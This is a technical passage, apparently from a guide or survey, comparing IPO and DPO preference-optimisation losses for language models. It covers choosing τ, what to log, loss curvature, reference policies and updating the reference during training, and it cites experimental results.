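The argument for averaging per-token log-ratios instead of summing them is that sums over long responses vary more, so under the squared loss the long pairs have the largest errors and influence training the most. The drawback is that averaging changes what τ regularises. Averaging is equivalent to applying the ordinary loss to an altered policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to π(y|x)^(1/|y|), and to a reference policy altered in the same way. The normalising constants cancel within a pair, as Z(x) did in DPO. The KL penalty then applies between the two altered policies, but the model generates text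 from the unaltered one.

The 2024 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, for TRL version 0.9.4, stated that the IPO loss averages over the response, whereas the DPO loss sums. It credited the averaging to the IPO paper by Azar and colleagues, but the formula in that paper uses whole-response probabilities. The practice also seems to have varied between versions of TRL. *RLHF and alternatives*, Argilla's series of practical guides, told readers that they had to use TRL's main development branch for IPO because of a discrepancy. Results from different releases may therefore not be comparable.

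The current documentation identifies β with the paper's τ and gives its default as 0.1, but no longer states whether IPO sums or averages token log-probabilities. It lists length normalisation separately, as a variant of the logistic loss. Anyone training with the library can find out which rule it uses by calculating the loss for one pair by hand under both rules and comparing the results with the trainer's figure. This only works after training has changed the policy, because both rules give h = 0 at the start.

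### Choosing τ

Calandriello and colleagues tried five values of τ between 0.1 and 10. They trained a model of 770 million parameters to summarise articles, sampling new pairs from the policy throughout and labelling them with a separate preference model. They saved the policy every 2,000 steps, up to 30,000, and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, compare each saved policy's summaries with those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. IPO and DPO scored about the same at small τ, but IPO's score fell much faster as τ grew. The best τ was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. Runs with a larger τ took longer to reach their best score, so a comparison at a fixed early step would favour small values.

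The difference between those two best values roughly fits the two-response example in the previous section, where DPO's gap was at least about four times IPO's. Much of IPO's faster decline may therefore come from comparing the losses at equal τ, where IPO regularises more.

The meaning of τ = 1 in that experiment is less clear. If the code summed log-probabilities, the exact solution changes the odds between any two summaries by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. A policy that close to its reference can beat it at most 62% of the time, whatever the judge. Yet the IPO policy won 79% of comparisons against the reinforcement learning policy, which Calandriello and colleagues had chosen for its performance against the supervised model from which all the runs started. Averaging over tokens would explain the discrepancy, since an average gap of even a few tenths per token allows a much larger change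 in the odds. So would a network that ended up far from the exact solution. Either way, τ = 1 is not a safe value to copy into code that sums log-probabilities.

The gap itself is a better starting point. A total gap of 5 multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred response by about 150, and a gap of 1 by 2.7. Engineers can pick a plausible gap, convert it to τ using the convention and token rule of their own code, and then try values several times larger and smaller. They should compare the resulting policies on freshly generated responses, not by training loss, because the loss starts at 1/(4τ²), which is 25 at τ = 0.1 and 0.25 at τ = 1.

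### One margin for every pair

A dataset usually mixes near-ties with pairs where one response is clearly better, and IPO gives them all the same target. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that this exaggerates close preferences and understates clear ones. Measured as τh, the target is 1/2 whether the true difference in reward is 0.1 or 5. Rho also cites earlier work on β-DPO, which adjusts τ for each batch. That work found that clear pairs do better with a large τ and close pairs with a small one.

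The objection is stronger the more the network memorises individual labels. When a pair has many labels, IPO already scales the gap to (2p − 1)/(2τ), which is a tenth of the margin at p = 0.55. With one label per pair, the gap shrinks this way only if the network treats similar pairs alike, so that opposite labels on near-ties cancel out.

Rho's alternative keeps the logistic loss and gives each pair its own weight. A reward model, trained first on the same data, estimates the difference in reward g between the preferred and the dispreferred response. The method then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

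σ(c·g)/σ(g)

The coefficient c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. With enough labels, the optimum for a close pair is τh = c·g, compared with τh = g under DPO.

This amplifies close preferences, but it also discounts labels that contradict the reward model. With c near 4, a value Rho uses as the maximum in one test, a pair with g = 1 gets a weight of 1.34, while a pair whose label contradicts the reward model (g = −1) gets 0.07. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving these labels little weight.

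The weight damps clear pairs only slightly. To keep training stable, Rho sets the weight to 1 whenever a label contradicts the reward model by more than a threshold. The optimal τh is then at most 0.69 below g, however small c is, so a pair with g = 10 still has an optimum of at least 9.3. If a pair has only one label, the weight changes how fast the gap grows but doesn't limit how large it gets.

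Rho tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 97,712 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged the results on 1,000 held-out posts, seeing each pair in both orders. The figures are win rate minus loss rate, in percentage points, across a range of sampling temperatures.

| Opponent | Net win rate of Margin Adaptive DPO |
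|---|---|
| IPO | 64.8 to 68.0 |
| DPO | 30.9 to 35.0 |
| β-DPO | 2.2 to 11.3 |

Rho also compared partial versions of the method with the model before fine-tuning. Amplifying close pairs alone gave a net win rate of 80 to 83, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. Damping clear pairs alone gave 48 to 52, a small gain over DPO that is consistent with the small change in the optimum.

Rho attributes IPO's poor results to its uniform margin, but the settings may be equally responsible. Rho tuned β over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which correspond to margins of 50, 10 and 5. Calandriello and colleagues' best value lies well outside that range, and if the IPO code averaged over tokens, all three margins were unreachable. The new method also used a reward model, which IPO lacks. A cleaner test would keep the squared loss and compare one shared margin with a separate margin for each pair, taken from the same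 reward model. Rho does not claim that the method is generally better, having tested only one model family on one task.

### What to log

One way to detect a badly set margin is to check "rewards/margins", where Hugging Face's trainer records the average of τh. If the code sums log-probabilities in both the loss and the logged metric, the IPO target for this metric is 0.5 for any τ.

If the mean gap stays far below the target and the loss stays near 1/(4τ²), the margin is too large to reach in the time available. The length of the run then regularises the policy, as it does under DPO. If the mean settles above the target, the learning rate or the code is probably wrong, since the average gap over the training pairs cannot exceed 1/(2τ) at the exact minimum.

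The mean gap can also equal the target while individual pairs are far from it. The average loss is the squared distance of the mean gap from the target plus the variance of h, so when the mean is on target, all the remaining loss is variance. The share of pairs past the target helps to interpret this loss, but TRL's standard metrics don't include it. The nearest metric, "rewards/accuracies", is the share of pairs with h above zero, which can reach 100% while every pair is still short of the target. Both measures are also worth computing on held-out pairs. If training pairs cluster at the target while held-out gaps stay near zero, the policy is memorising labels.

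Finally, the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses need separate curves, because the squared loss depends only on the gap between them. If the target gap is 5, the loss is zero whether y_w rose by 5 and y_l did not change, or y_w fell by 40 and y_l fell by 45. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the gap by suppressing the dispreferred response rather than by raising the preferred one, and the squared loss doesn't prevent this. When both curves fall, probability is moving to text that appears in neither response. Raising τ reduces the pressure to widen the gap, and the trainer can also add a separately weighted supervised loss on the preferred responses.

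## Choosing between the squared loss and the logistic loss

IPO's main advantage over DPO is that its loss has a finite minimum when all the labels for a pair agree. Most runs stop well before reaching a minimum, though, so the choice also depends on how the two losses behave during training and how they affect responses that aren't in the dataset. Experiments on language models have had mixed results. In one, DPO collapsed within about two passes over the data while IPO remained stable. In another, on a larger chat model, DPO did better.

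### One family of losses

Tang and colleagues describe a family of losses in which each method applies its own convex function f to a scaled gap z, which is τh for DPO and 2τh for IPO. A third method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), uses the hinge loss from support vector machines, which decreases linearly until z reaches 1 and is flat after that. The original SLiC also had a supervised term and did not include a reference policy in the gap.

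| Method | f(z) | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 3 | Curvature at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−z)) | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | −2 | 4 | 2 |

Past z = 1, then, SLiC neither widens the gap, as DPO does, nor narrows it, as IPO does.

Close to the reference policy, DPO and IPO are more alike than the table suggests. Expanding the DPO loss to second order around h = 0 gives

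log 2 − τh/2 + τ²h²/8

Near h = 0, the DPO loss is approximately a squared loss with its minimum at h = 2/τ, four times IPO's margin at the same τ. Early in a run, DPO therefore regularises about as much as IPO would with a quarter of the τ. The approximation fails before h reaches 2/τ, where the true DPO loss still has about a quarter of its initial slope.

Tang and colleagues trained summarisation policies for 20,000 steps with several losses and many values of τ, to test whether the shape of the loss matters once τ is tuned. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the true judge. Under every loss, the win rate first rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, then fell as the policy over-optimised. The peak win rates were about equal and occurred at similar KL divergences. In the notation used here, the squared loss did best at a τ of about 0.5 and the logistic loss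 at about 10. Both optima are approximate, but their ratio of about 20 is much larger than four, which suggests that the long tail of the logistic loss matters too.

This is good evidence that the two losses can produce equally good policies, but weaker evidence that they are equally safe to train with. Tang and colleagues scored each setting by the 90th percentile of its checkpoints, so a run that peaks early and then collapses can still score well.

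### Curvature

The curvature of a loss is its second derivative with respect to h. For IPO it is 2 at every gap. For DPO it is

τ²·σ(τh)·σ(−τh)

which is largest at h = 0 and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Where the curvature is low, a large change in the policy barely changes the loss, so a nearly minimal loss says little about where the policy has ended up.

If τ is 0.1 and judges prefer y_w 99% of the time, a gap of 46 minimises DPO's expected loss. A policy with a gap of 69 overstates the preference as 99.9%, but this raises the expected loss by only 0.014. If the judges were evenly split, an error of the same size in the gap would raise it by 0.56, about 40 times as much. Under IPO, an error of a given size raises the expected loss by the same amount whatever the preference.

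Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, turn this observation into a bound. They compare the trained policy π with a benchmark π*, the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, and they assume that such a policy exists. Averaged over prompts, and leaving out constant factors,

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(C·ε/c) + e^R·C·ε/c

Here ε is the amount by which the expected loss of π exceeds that of π*, c is the curvature around the benchmark, and R is a limit on the size of the gap. C measures how well the data covers the benchmark's responses. The squared disagreement between π and π* on responses produced by π* can be up to C times their squared disagreement on responses from the dataset. C is large when π* often produces responses that are rare in the dataset.

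The bound improves as c grows, which favours the squared loss, but the two losses have different benchmarks. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, DPO's benchmark is the policy that RLHF is meant to produce. The squared loss has an exact benchmark only if the preference probability is a linear function of the difference in reward, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic. If one response beats a second 90% of the time and the second beats a third 90% of the time, the linear rule gives the first a 130% chance of beating the third, which is impossible. IPO's derivation avoids this problem by fitting average win rates instead of the preference on each pair.

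The other difficulty is that R can matter far more than c, because R appears in an exponent. A DPO run that stopped while its gaps were small would avoid most of the damage, but it would have a larger ε.

### A summarisation experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the theory on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned on the preferred summaries. They tried each loss with and without a base policy, which is the model whose log-probabilities are subtracted inside the gap. Using the fine-tuned model as the base policy gives DPO and IPO.

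Each run lasted 20,000 steps with 32 pairs per step. Agarwal and colleagues tried three values of the scale factor β for each loss. The logistic loss did best at 0.1, the lowest value. The squared loss did about equally well at all three, and they report its results at 0.5, which corresponds to a τ of 0.25 and a target margin of 2. At regular intervals, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the policy's summaries with those of the fine-tuned model, using a prompt that specified very short, high-quality summaries.

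Both logistic runs peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared runs peaked at about the same point but stayed near their best level for the rest of training. The table gives the average gap in the last batch and the curvature there.

| Loss | Base policy | Final gap | Curvature as reported | Curvature with respect to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Fine-tuned model | 73.2 | 0.00066 | 0.0000066 |
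| Logistic | None | 72.9 | 0.00068 | 0.0000068 |
| Squared | Fine-tuned model | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Squared | None | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The reported curvatures match the second derivative with respect to βh. The last column converts them to the gap itself, which makes the difference between the losses about 25 times larger. The values of e^R differ even more, from about 110 for a gap of 4.7 to more than 10³¹ for a gap of 73. When e^R is that large, the bound no longer guarantees anything about the logistic runs. It is consistent with their collapse but doesn't predict its timing.

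The squared loss's final gap of 4.7 is more than twice the target of 2, which is odd because the average gap cannot exceed the target at the exact minimum. Agarwal and colleagues use the figure to estimate the largest size of the gap, so it may be an average of absolute values. If it is not, the run ended far from its minimum.

With the squared loss, dropping the reference policy made the summaries slightly but consistently worse. Without it, the loss pushes log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] towards 2 for every pair. In the invented pair from the previous section, where the reference policy gave totals of −123 and −94, that log-ratio starts at −29 and would have to rise by 31. Another pair might start at 29 and have to fall by 27, even though the policy already gives the preferred response a higher probability. Much of the training then removes differences in length and fluency that are unrelated to the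 labels. The summaries might have worsened more if nothing else had kept the policy close to the fine-tuned model, but these runs started from that model and included a small KL penalty towards it.

With the logistic loss, the judge slightly preferred the run without a base policy at first, then strongly preferred the run with one after about 5,000 steps. Both runs had collapsed by then, so the comparison means little.

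The peak at 2,000 steps came after 64,000 pairs. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, count 92,900 training pairs in the same dataset, so the peak came after about two-thirds of a pass, and the full run made almost seven passes. The peak also coincided with the end of warm-up, when the learning rate reached its full value of 0.0001. Tang and colleagues used learning rates three to ten times lower and a wider range of τ. A lower rate would probably have delayed DPO's collapse, and a larger τ might have too.

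In this experiment, which Agarwal and colleagues call small, IPO was much less sensitive to when training stopped. The experiment used one model and one dataset, so it can't establish how general that finding is, and it doesn't show that IPO learns better summaries.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

In all four of Agarwal and colleagues' runs, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the dispreferred summaries fell, mildly under the squared loss and steeply under the logistic loss. They suspect that the fall caused the collapse, which is plausible, but they didn't test this separately, for example by keeping the preferred summaries' log-probabilities from falling.

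The gradient shows how the winner can lose probability. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). A small step that widens the gap moves the weights along g_w − g_l, and this changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to

g_w·g_w − g_w·g_l

If the policy were a table with a separate score for each response, this expression would always be positive. In a network, the two responses share weights, and if they also share much of their text, g_w and g_l point in similar directions. When g_l is also longer than g_w, the expression can be negative. Both losses use this direction whenever they widen a gap, so both can lower the winner's probability. The squared loss does this less because it stops widening the gap at the target.

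A drop in the preferred response's probability isn't always a bad sign. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, three responses lie along a line at positions 0, 0.5 and 1, and the policy has a single weight w, with probabilities proportional to exp(w × position). The reference policy is uniform, so w starts at 0. The dataset compares only the first two responses, and judges prefer the second. At τ = 0.5, IPO's target margin is 1, which requires w = 2. The probabilities then become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred response has fallen from 0.33 to 0.24, while the third response, which the dataset never compares, has risen from 0.33 to 0.67.

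If quality keeps rising along the line, this extrapolation is correct. Song and colleagues found the same pattern under DPO in a simulation with 100 responses, half of them absent from the data. The preferred responses became less likely on average, while the best response, which was absent from the data, became more likely. But the simulated reward was linear in the features the policy used, so the extrapolation was correct by design. On real text, the probability may go to better responses or to nonsense, and because the loss is the same in both cases, only new samples from the policy can show which has happened.

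### Responses missing from the data

Azar and colleagues' case of three responses, only two of which the dataset compares, shows how little an offline loss controls elsewhere. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, the first response always beats the second, and τ is 0.5. The IPO loss is then zero whenever the first response is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the second, whatever the probability of the third:

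| First response | Second response | Third response | IPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.04 |

A KL penalty would distinguish these policies, but the IPO loss doesn't, so which one training reaches depends on the path it takes. For a table of scores that starts at the reference policy, plain gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount, and the third response ends with a harmless probability of 0.31. For a network with shared weights, a harmless result isn't guaranteed, as the example with positions on a line showed.

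Song and colleagues make the case more extreme by letting the reference policy give the third response zero probability. Any policy that gives it some probability then has infinite KL divergence from the reference, yet some of these policies still minimise the IPO loss exactly. They prove a similar result for DPO, even when its implied rewards are nearly correct on the reference policy's own responses. They conclude that both losses need global coverage, meaning that no policy under consideration may give any response more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. RLHF needs less coverage, because if its reward model's scores stay between −B and B, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2B/τ, whatever the data covered.

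A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the KL divergence can't be infinite in practice, but it can be large. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of exp(−100), a typical value for a particular paragraph, moving a tenth of the policy's probability onto that response adds almost 10 to the KL divergence. At τ = 0.5 the penalty would be nearly 5, while the win rate in IPO's underlying objective can never rise by more than 1.

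Tang and colleagues explain how KL regularisation differs from the regularisation in an offline loss. The gradient of the KL divergence is the same as that of a squared log-ratio averaged over responses from the current policy, whereas an offline loss averages its squared penalty over the dataset's responses. In their summarisation runs with the squared loss, the KL divergence and the squared penalty rose together while the policy stayed near the reference. At small τ, the policy moved further away and the relationship weakened. The choice of loss also made little difference to the KL divergence at these values, so IPO's stronger regularisation is mainly a benefit at moderate and large τ.

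One fix is Song and colleagues' HyPO, which adds the missing KL penalty directly. It keeps the DPO loss on the offline pairs and computes the penalty on fresh samples, which need no labels. After one pass over TL;DR with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO, and the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 50% instead of 44%. Training took four to five hours instead of one to two. Song and colleagues didn't try HyPO with IPO, but the method doesn't depend on the logistic loss.

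### An objection to both losses

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) argues that DPO and IPO share two faults, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument. Their ideal policy reproduces human preferences in proportion, so if people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, the policy should write it four times as often as the other.

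Hu and colleagues point out that both losses change a policy even when it is already good. Suppose the reference policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, matching the preference probabilities. The ideal gap is then zero, but at τ = 1 the best gap is 0.3 under IPO and 1.39 under DPO, so IPO raises the preferred response's probability to 0.84 and DPO raises it to 0.94. At τ = 0.1, IPO raises it to 0.99. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss of this family can improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without also changing it on some prompts where the reference is ideal. The proof assumes that each prompt has one pair of responses, and that some prompt where the reference is poor has the same preference probability as some prompt where it is ideal.

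The mathematics is right, but whether the result is a fault depends on what the 80% means. If it reflects judges' mistakes about which answer is correct, the policy should favour the better answer by more than four to one. If it reflects real differences in taste, writing the less popular response 20% of the time may be reasonable. RLHF has the same property, since it rewards a policy for writing better responses more often. The objection is therefore to maximising reward, and is not a reason to prefer either DPO or IPO.

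The other alleged fault concerns extreme values of τ. As τ falls to zero, both losses put all the probability on one response instead of approaching the proportional policy. Hu and colleagues demonstrate this with τ = 0.00001, where IPO's target margin is 50,000, a setting that no one would use on a language model. They acknowledge that only IPO always returns to the reference policy as τ grows. This favours IPO for datasets with one label per pair.

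Their preferred alternative includes another squared loss. It compares probabilities instead of log-ratios:

(π(y_w)/[π(y_w) + π(y_l)] − t)²

The target t is a weighted average of 1 and the same fraction under the reference policy. The loss is bounded, but its gradient vanishes when one response is much more likely than the other. If the log-probability of y_l exceeds that of y_w by 25, as in the previous section's invented pair, the slope is of the order of 10⁻¹¹ when the code sums log-probabilities over tokens. The pair then has almost no influence on training, even though the policy ranks it wrongly.

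### Larger models

Hu and colleagues also compared the methods on Llama-3-Base-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained a fine-tuned version of it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences over chat responses. AlpacaEval 2 measured how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the model's answers to its own on 805 questions. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

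| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| DPO | 14.6 | 16.7 |
| Hu and colleagues' squared loss on probabilities | 14.6 | 20.3 |

DPO beat IPO by 3.4 points on both measures. With 805 questions, the standard error of each win rate is a little over 1 point, so the difference is probably real. Hu and colleagues used reasonable settings for both methods, taking the best τ values from an earlier study (0.05 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO). However, their batch size differed from that study's, and they didn't tune again.

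Rho's results on a 7-billion-parameter model, described in the previous section, also favoured DPO, although the margins tried for IPO may have been far too large. Neither experiment contradicts Agarwal and colleagues, whose main finding concerned training past the peak, but together they are evidence against any general claim that IPO produces better policies.

### Which data and training lengths favour each loss

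The squared loss is the safer choice when a dataset has one label per pair and engineers plan several passes over it. It also suits teams that lack the resources to generate and judge responses at many checkpoints, because stopping late does less harm. These advantages hold only if the model can reach the loss's target. With a margin of 50, or with an averaged log-ratio and τ = 0.1, the loss keeps widening the gaps between preferred and rejected responses for the whole run, much as DPO does.

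Present evidence suggests that the logistic loss is at least as good as the squared loss for a single pass or less at a low learning rate, and the 8-billion-parameter comparison favours it. Engineers should save checkpoints throughout that pass, because DPO produced its best summaries on TL;DR before the first pass ended. The theoretical case for DPO is also stronger when each pair has many labels that disagree and Bradley-Terry fits them well. When some pairs have gaps far on the wrong side, DPO's bounded gradient keeps those pairs from dominating a batch.

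If the dataset contains few responses like those the policy now writes, changing the loss won't help much, because neither loss controls responses unlike those in the dataset. The remedy is to sample from the policy, either to compute a KL penalty or to collect new preference pairs.

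## Choosing the reference policy and updating it during training

Changing the reference policy takes much less work than sampling and labelling new pairs, because the reference only supplies two log-probabilities for each pair. Engineers can use a different model as the reference, train without a reference, or replace the reference with newer copies of the policy during training. Updating the reference this way has raised IPO's scores on chat benchmarks, but each update also loosens the limit on how far the policy can drift from the original model.

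### Three roles for one model

In the simplest run, a single supervised fine-tuned model provides the starting weights, generates the responses in the preference data and serves as the frozen reference policy. The sampling policy determines which responses the loss compares, and the reference policy determines where the log-ratio gap h is zero. The starting weights don't appear in the loss, but they influence which policy a run reaches, because many policies have the same loss on a finite dataset.

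If the starting weights and the reference come from different models, h isn't zero when training begins. Suppose the target margin is 5, the starting model's log-probability is 2 higher for y_w than for y_l, and the reference's is 8 lower. Then h starts at 10, twice the target, and the first IPO steps lower the odds of y_w relative to y_l, even though the starting model already gave y_w the higher probability.

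### What zero loss leaves wrong

Grouping the reference policy's terms with the margin gives the IPO loss as

(log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2τ))²

so the target for the policy's own log-ratio is the reference's log-ratio plus the margin. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, describes the reference in DPO similarly, as a margin that differs from pair to pair. The policy can therefore meet its target and still rank a pair wrongly, as in the earlier example where a gap of 5 moved the log-ratio only from −29 to −24. The table assumes a margin of 5 (τ = 0.1), except in the last column.

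| Log-ratio of y_w to y_l under the reference | Log-ratio under the policy at zero loss | τ at which zero loss gives the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | any |
| −3 | 2 | below 0.17 |
| −8 | −3 | below 0.063 |
| −29 | −24 | below 0.017 |

In the third row, the reference makes the worse response about 3,000 times as likely as the better one, and a perfectly trained policy still makes it about 20 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, zero IPO loss implies a wrong ranking if the reference's log-ratio is below −1/(2τ).

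DPO has no fixed stopping point, so it can eventually correct any ranking, but the loss on the pair may have to fall very low first. At τ = 0.1, the DPO loss starts at 0.69. It must fall to 0.37 to correct the pair with a reference log-ratio of −8 (preferred over rejected response), and to 0.05 to correct the pair at −29.

Wrong rankings are common. Chen, Malladi and colleagues used human comparisons from the AlpacaFarm dataset to test four open chat models that had already been trained on preferences. By total log-probability, the models ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly. They also trained the open model Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. When the validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference ranked wrongly.

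These ranking errors are less serious than they sound. Many partly reflect length, because preferred responses tend to be longer and each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%. A chat model also never has to choose between two given texts. Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and in their DPO run it kept rising after the win rate had begun to fall. Setting the margin high enough to correct every pair would therefore be a mistake.

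Cho makes a related objection that DPO learns mostly from pairs the reference already ranks correctly. The argument uses a hinge version of the loss whose only margin is the reference's log-ratio. It doesn't apply to IPO, where every pair starts with the same derivative, −1/τ.

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same factor leaves h unchanged, so even a better reference doesn't limit the KL divergence.

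### Stronger models as references

Since the policy inherits the reference's ratios, a better reference might produce a better policy. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, using DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained two supervised fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. They tried three references for each model: itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at the best τ for each pair of model and reference.

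| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model in training, which probably means that the two share an architecture or pre-training data. The evidence is weak, because only the Mistral pairing produced a clear gain. Tulu gained 0.7 points with Llama-3-70B as its reference, which is within the benchmark's error. The models did not need to share a tokenizer, because the loss uses only the probability of the whole text.

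The best τ was 1 with the stronger reference that suited each model, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the model was its own reference. At τ = 1, even a 99% preference under DPO requires the model's log-ratio to differ from the reference's by only 4.6, so much of the training moves the model towards the stronger model's log-ratios. The gain may therefore be partly imitation. The Mistral model scored 20.25, no higher than its reference's own 20.55.

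With IPO, an outside reference can also cause very large gradients at the start of training. Two different models' log-probability margins on a long pair can differ by tens of units, so h starts far from its target for some pairs, and the gradient of the squared loss grows with that distance. The distribution of h is worth checking before the first step.

Several references can also share the role. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a loss that adds up one DPO loss per reference, with weights α_k that sum to one. The squared loss has a simpler version. If c_k is the log-ratio under reference k, m the margin and ℓ the policy's own log-ratio, then

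Σ_k α_k(ℓ − c_k − m)² = (ℓ − Σ_k α_k·c_k − m)² + constant

IPO with several reference policies is the same as IPO with one reference whose log-probabilities are weighted averages of the several references' log-probabilities. Engineers can compute these averages once and train as usual.

### Methods without a reference

DPO is still regularised when the reference policy is deleted. Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that the resulting loss corresponds to maximising reward plus τ times the policy's entropy. Apart from a constant, the entropy is minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so deleting the reference in effect replaces it with a uniform one, which gives gibberish the same probability as good prose. In their experiment on Mistral, this variant scored 12.84, against 16.25 for ordinary DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. Agarwal and colleagues also got slightly worse summaries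 when they dropped the reference from the squared loss.

Methods designed to work without a reference add something else to keep the policy in check:

| Method | What replaces the reference |
|---|---|
| SimPO | a constant margin and log-probabilities divided by length |
| SLiC-HF | a constant margin and a supervised loss on good responses |
| RRHF | log-probabilities divided by length and a supervised loss on the best response |
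| ORPO | a supervised loss on preferred responses |
| MPO | a supervised loss on the data that trained the original model |

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for SLiC-HF and RRHF, and Jiang and colleagues proposed MPO. A supervised loss falls only when the probability of particular texts rises, so it limits drift in a way that h cannot. These methods also save the memory that a second model needs. It is doubtful whether they perform better than a well-tuned reference. ORPO had outscored a published DPO model with τ = 0.1, but Liu, Liu and Cohan found that DPO with τ = 0.01 scored 16.25, against ORPO's 14.7 in a similar setting.

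### Soft and hard updates

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) keep the reference model but update it during training to follow the policy. Their version of IPO is named TR-IPO, after trust-region methods, which limit each stage of an optimisation to the neighbourhood of the current point. The dataset stays fixed. Let θ be the policy's weights and θ_ref the reference's. The two models are identical at the start.

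The soft update changes the reference after every step:

1. Compute the IPO loss on a batch, treating the reference's log-probabilities as constants.
2. Take one optimiser step on θ.
3. Set θ_ref to αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref.

The hard update changes it at intervals:

1. Train the policy for K steps with θ_ref fixed.
2. Copy θ into θ_ref.
3. Repeat until the run ends.

Soft and hard updates both rule out computing the reference's log-probabilities once in advance, so the reference model has to stay in memory. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, IPO took about 7% longer with soft updates and 3% longer with hard ones.

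"Soft" is a misleading name at the recommended settings, which are α = 0.6 for soft updates and K = 512 for hard updates in one set of experiments, and α = 0.8 and K = 32 in another. If the policy moves at a steady rate, a soft reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps, which is less than one step at α = 0.6. A hard reference trails it by about K/2 steps on average.

The lag determines how fast the policy can drift. IPO pushes the average gap no further than the margin, so over a long run the gap from the original model can grow by at most α/(1 − α) margins per step with soft updates, or 1/K margins per step with hard updates. These bounds assume that log-probabilities are linear in the weights, which is reasonable only over short distances.

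| Update | Average lag in steps | Fastest steady drift, in margins per step |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, α = 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Soft, α = 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Soft, α = 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Hard, K = 512 | 256 | 0.002 |
| Hard, K = 32 | 16 | 0.03 |

A single step of fine-tuning rarely moves the gap by a whole margin, so at α = 0.6 or 0.8 the gap measured against the current reference stays close to zero. The derivative of the IPO loss therefore stays close to −1/τ. The loss pushes the two responses apart with nearly constant force, so the learning rate and the length of the run determine how far the policy moves.

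A KL penalty weakens in the same way. *EMA Policy Gradient*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning with a moving-average reference, approximates the gradient of the KL divergence near the reference as F(θ − θ_ref), so halving the difference between the policy's weights θ and the reference's weights θ_ref halves the pull toward the reference. The matrix F measures how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its weights.

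### What repeated updates converge to

Hard updates have an exact solution if every phase runs to convergence. Let π_0 be the original model and w(y) the average win rate of y against the sampling policy μ. The first phase ends at IPO's closed form,

π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp(w(y)/τ)

where ∝ means equal up to a normalising constant. The second phase uses π_1 as its reference. The dataset hasn't changed, so neither have the win rates, and

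π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y)·exp(w(y)/τ) ∝ π_0(y)·exp(2w(y)/τ)

After n phases the exponent is n·w(y)/τ. That is the IPO optimum for a regularisation strength of τ/n with the original model as the reference. The sequence of phases ends where a single run would if it maximised

p(π ≻ μ) − (τ/n)·KL(π ‖ π_0)

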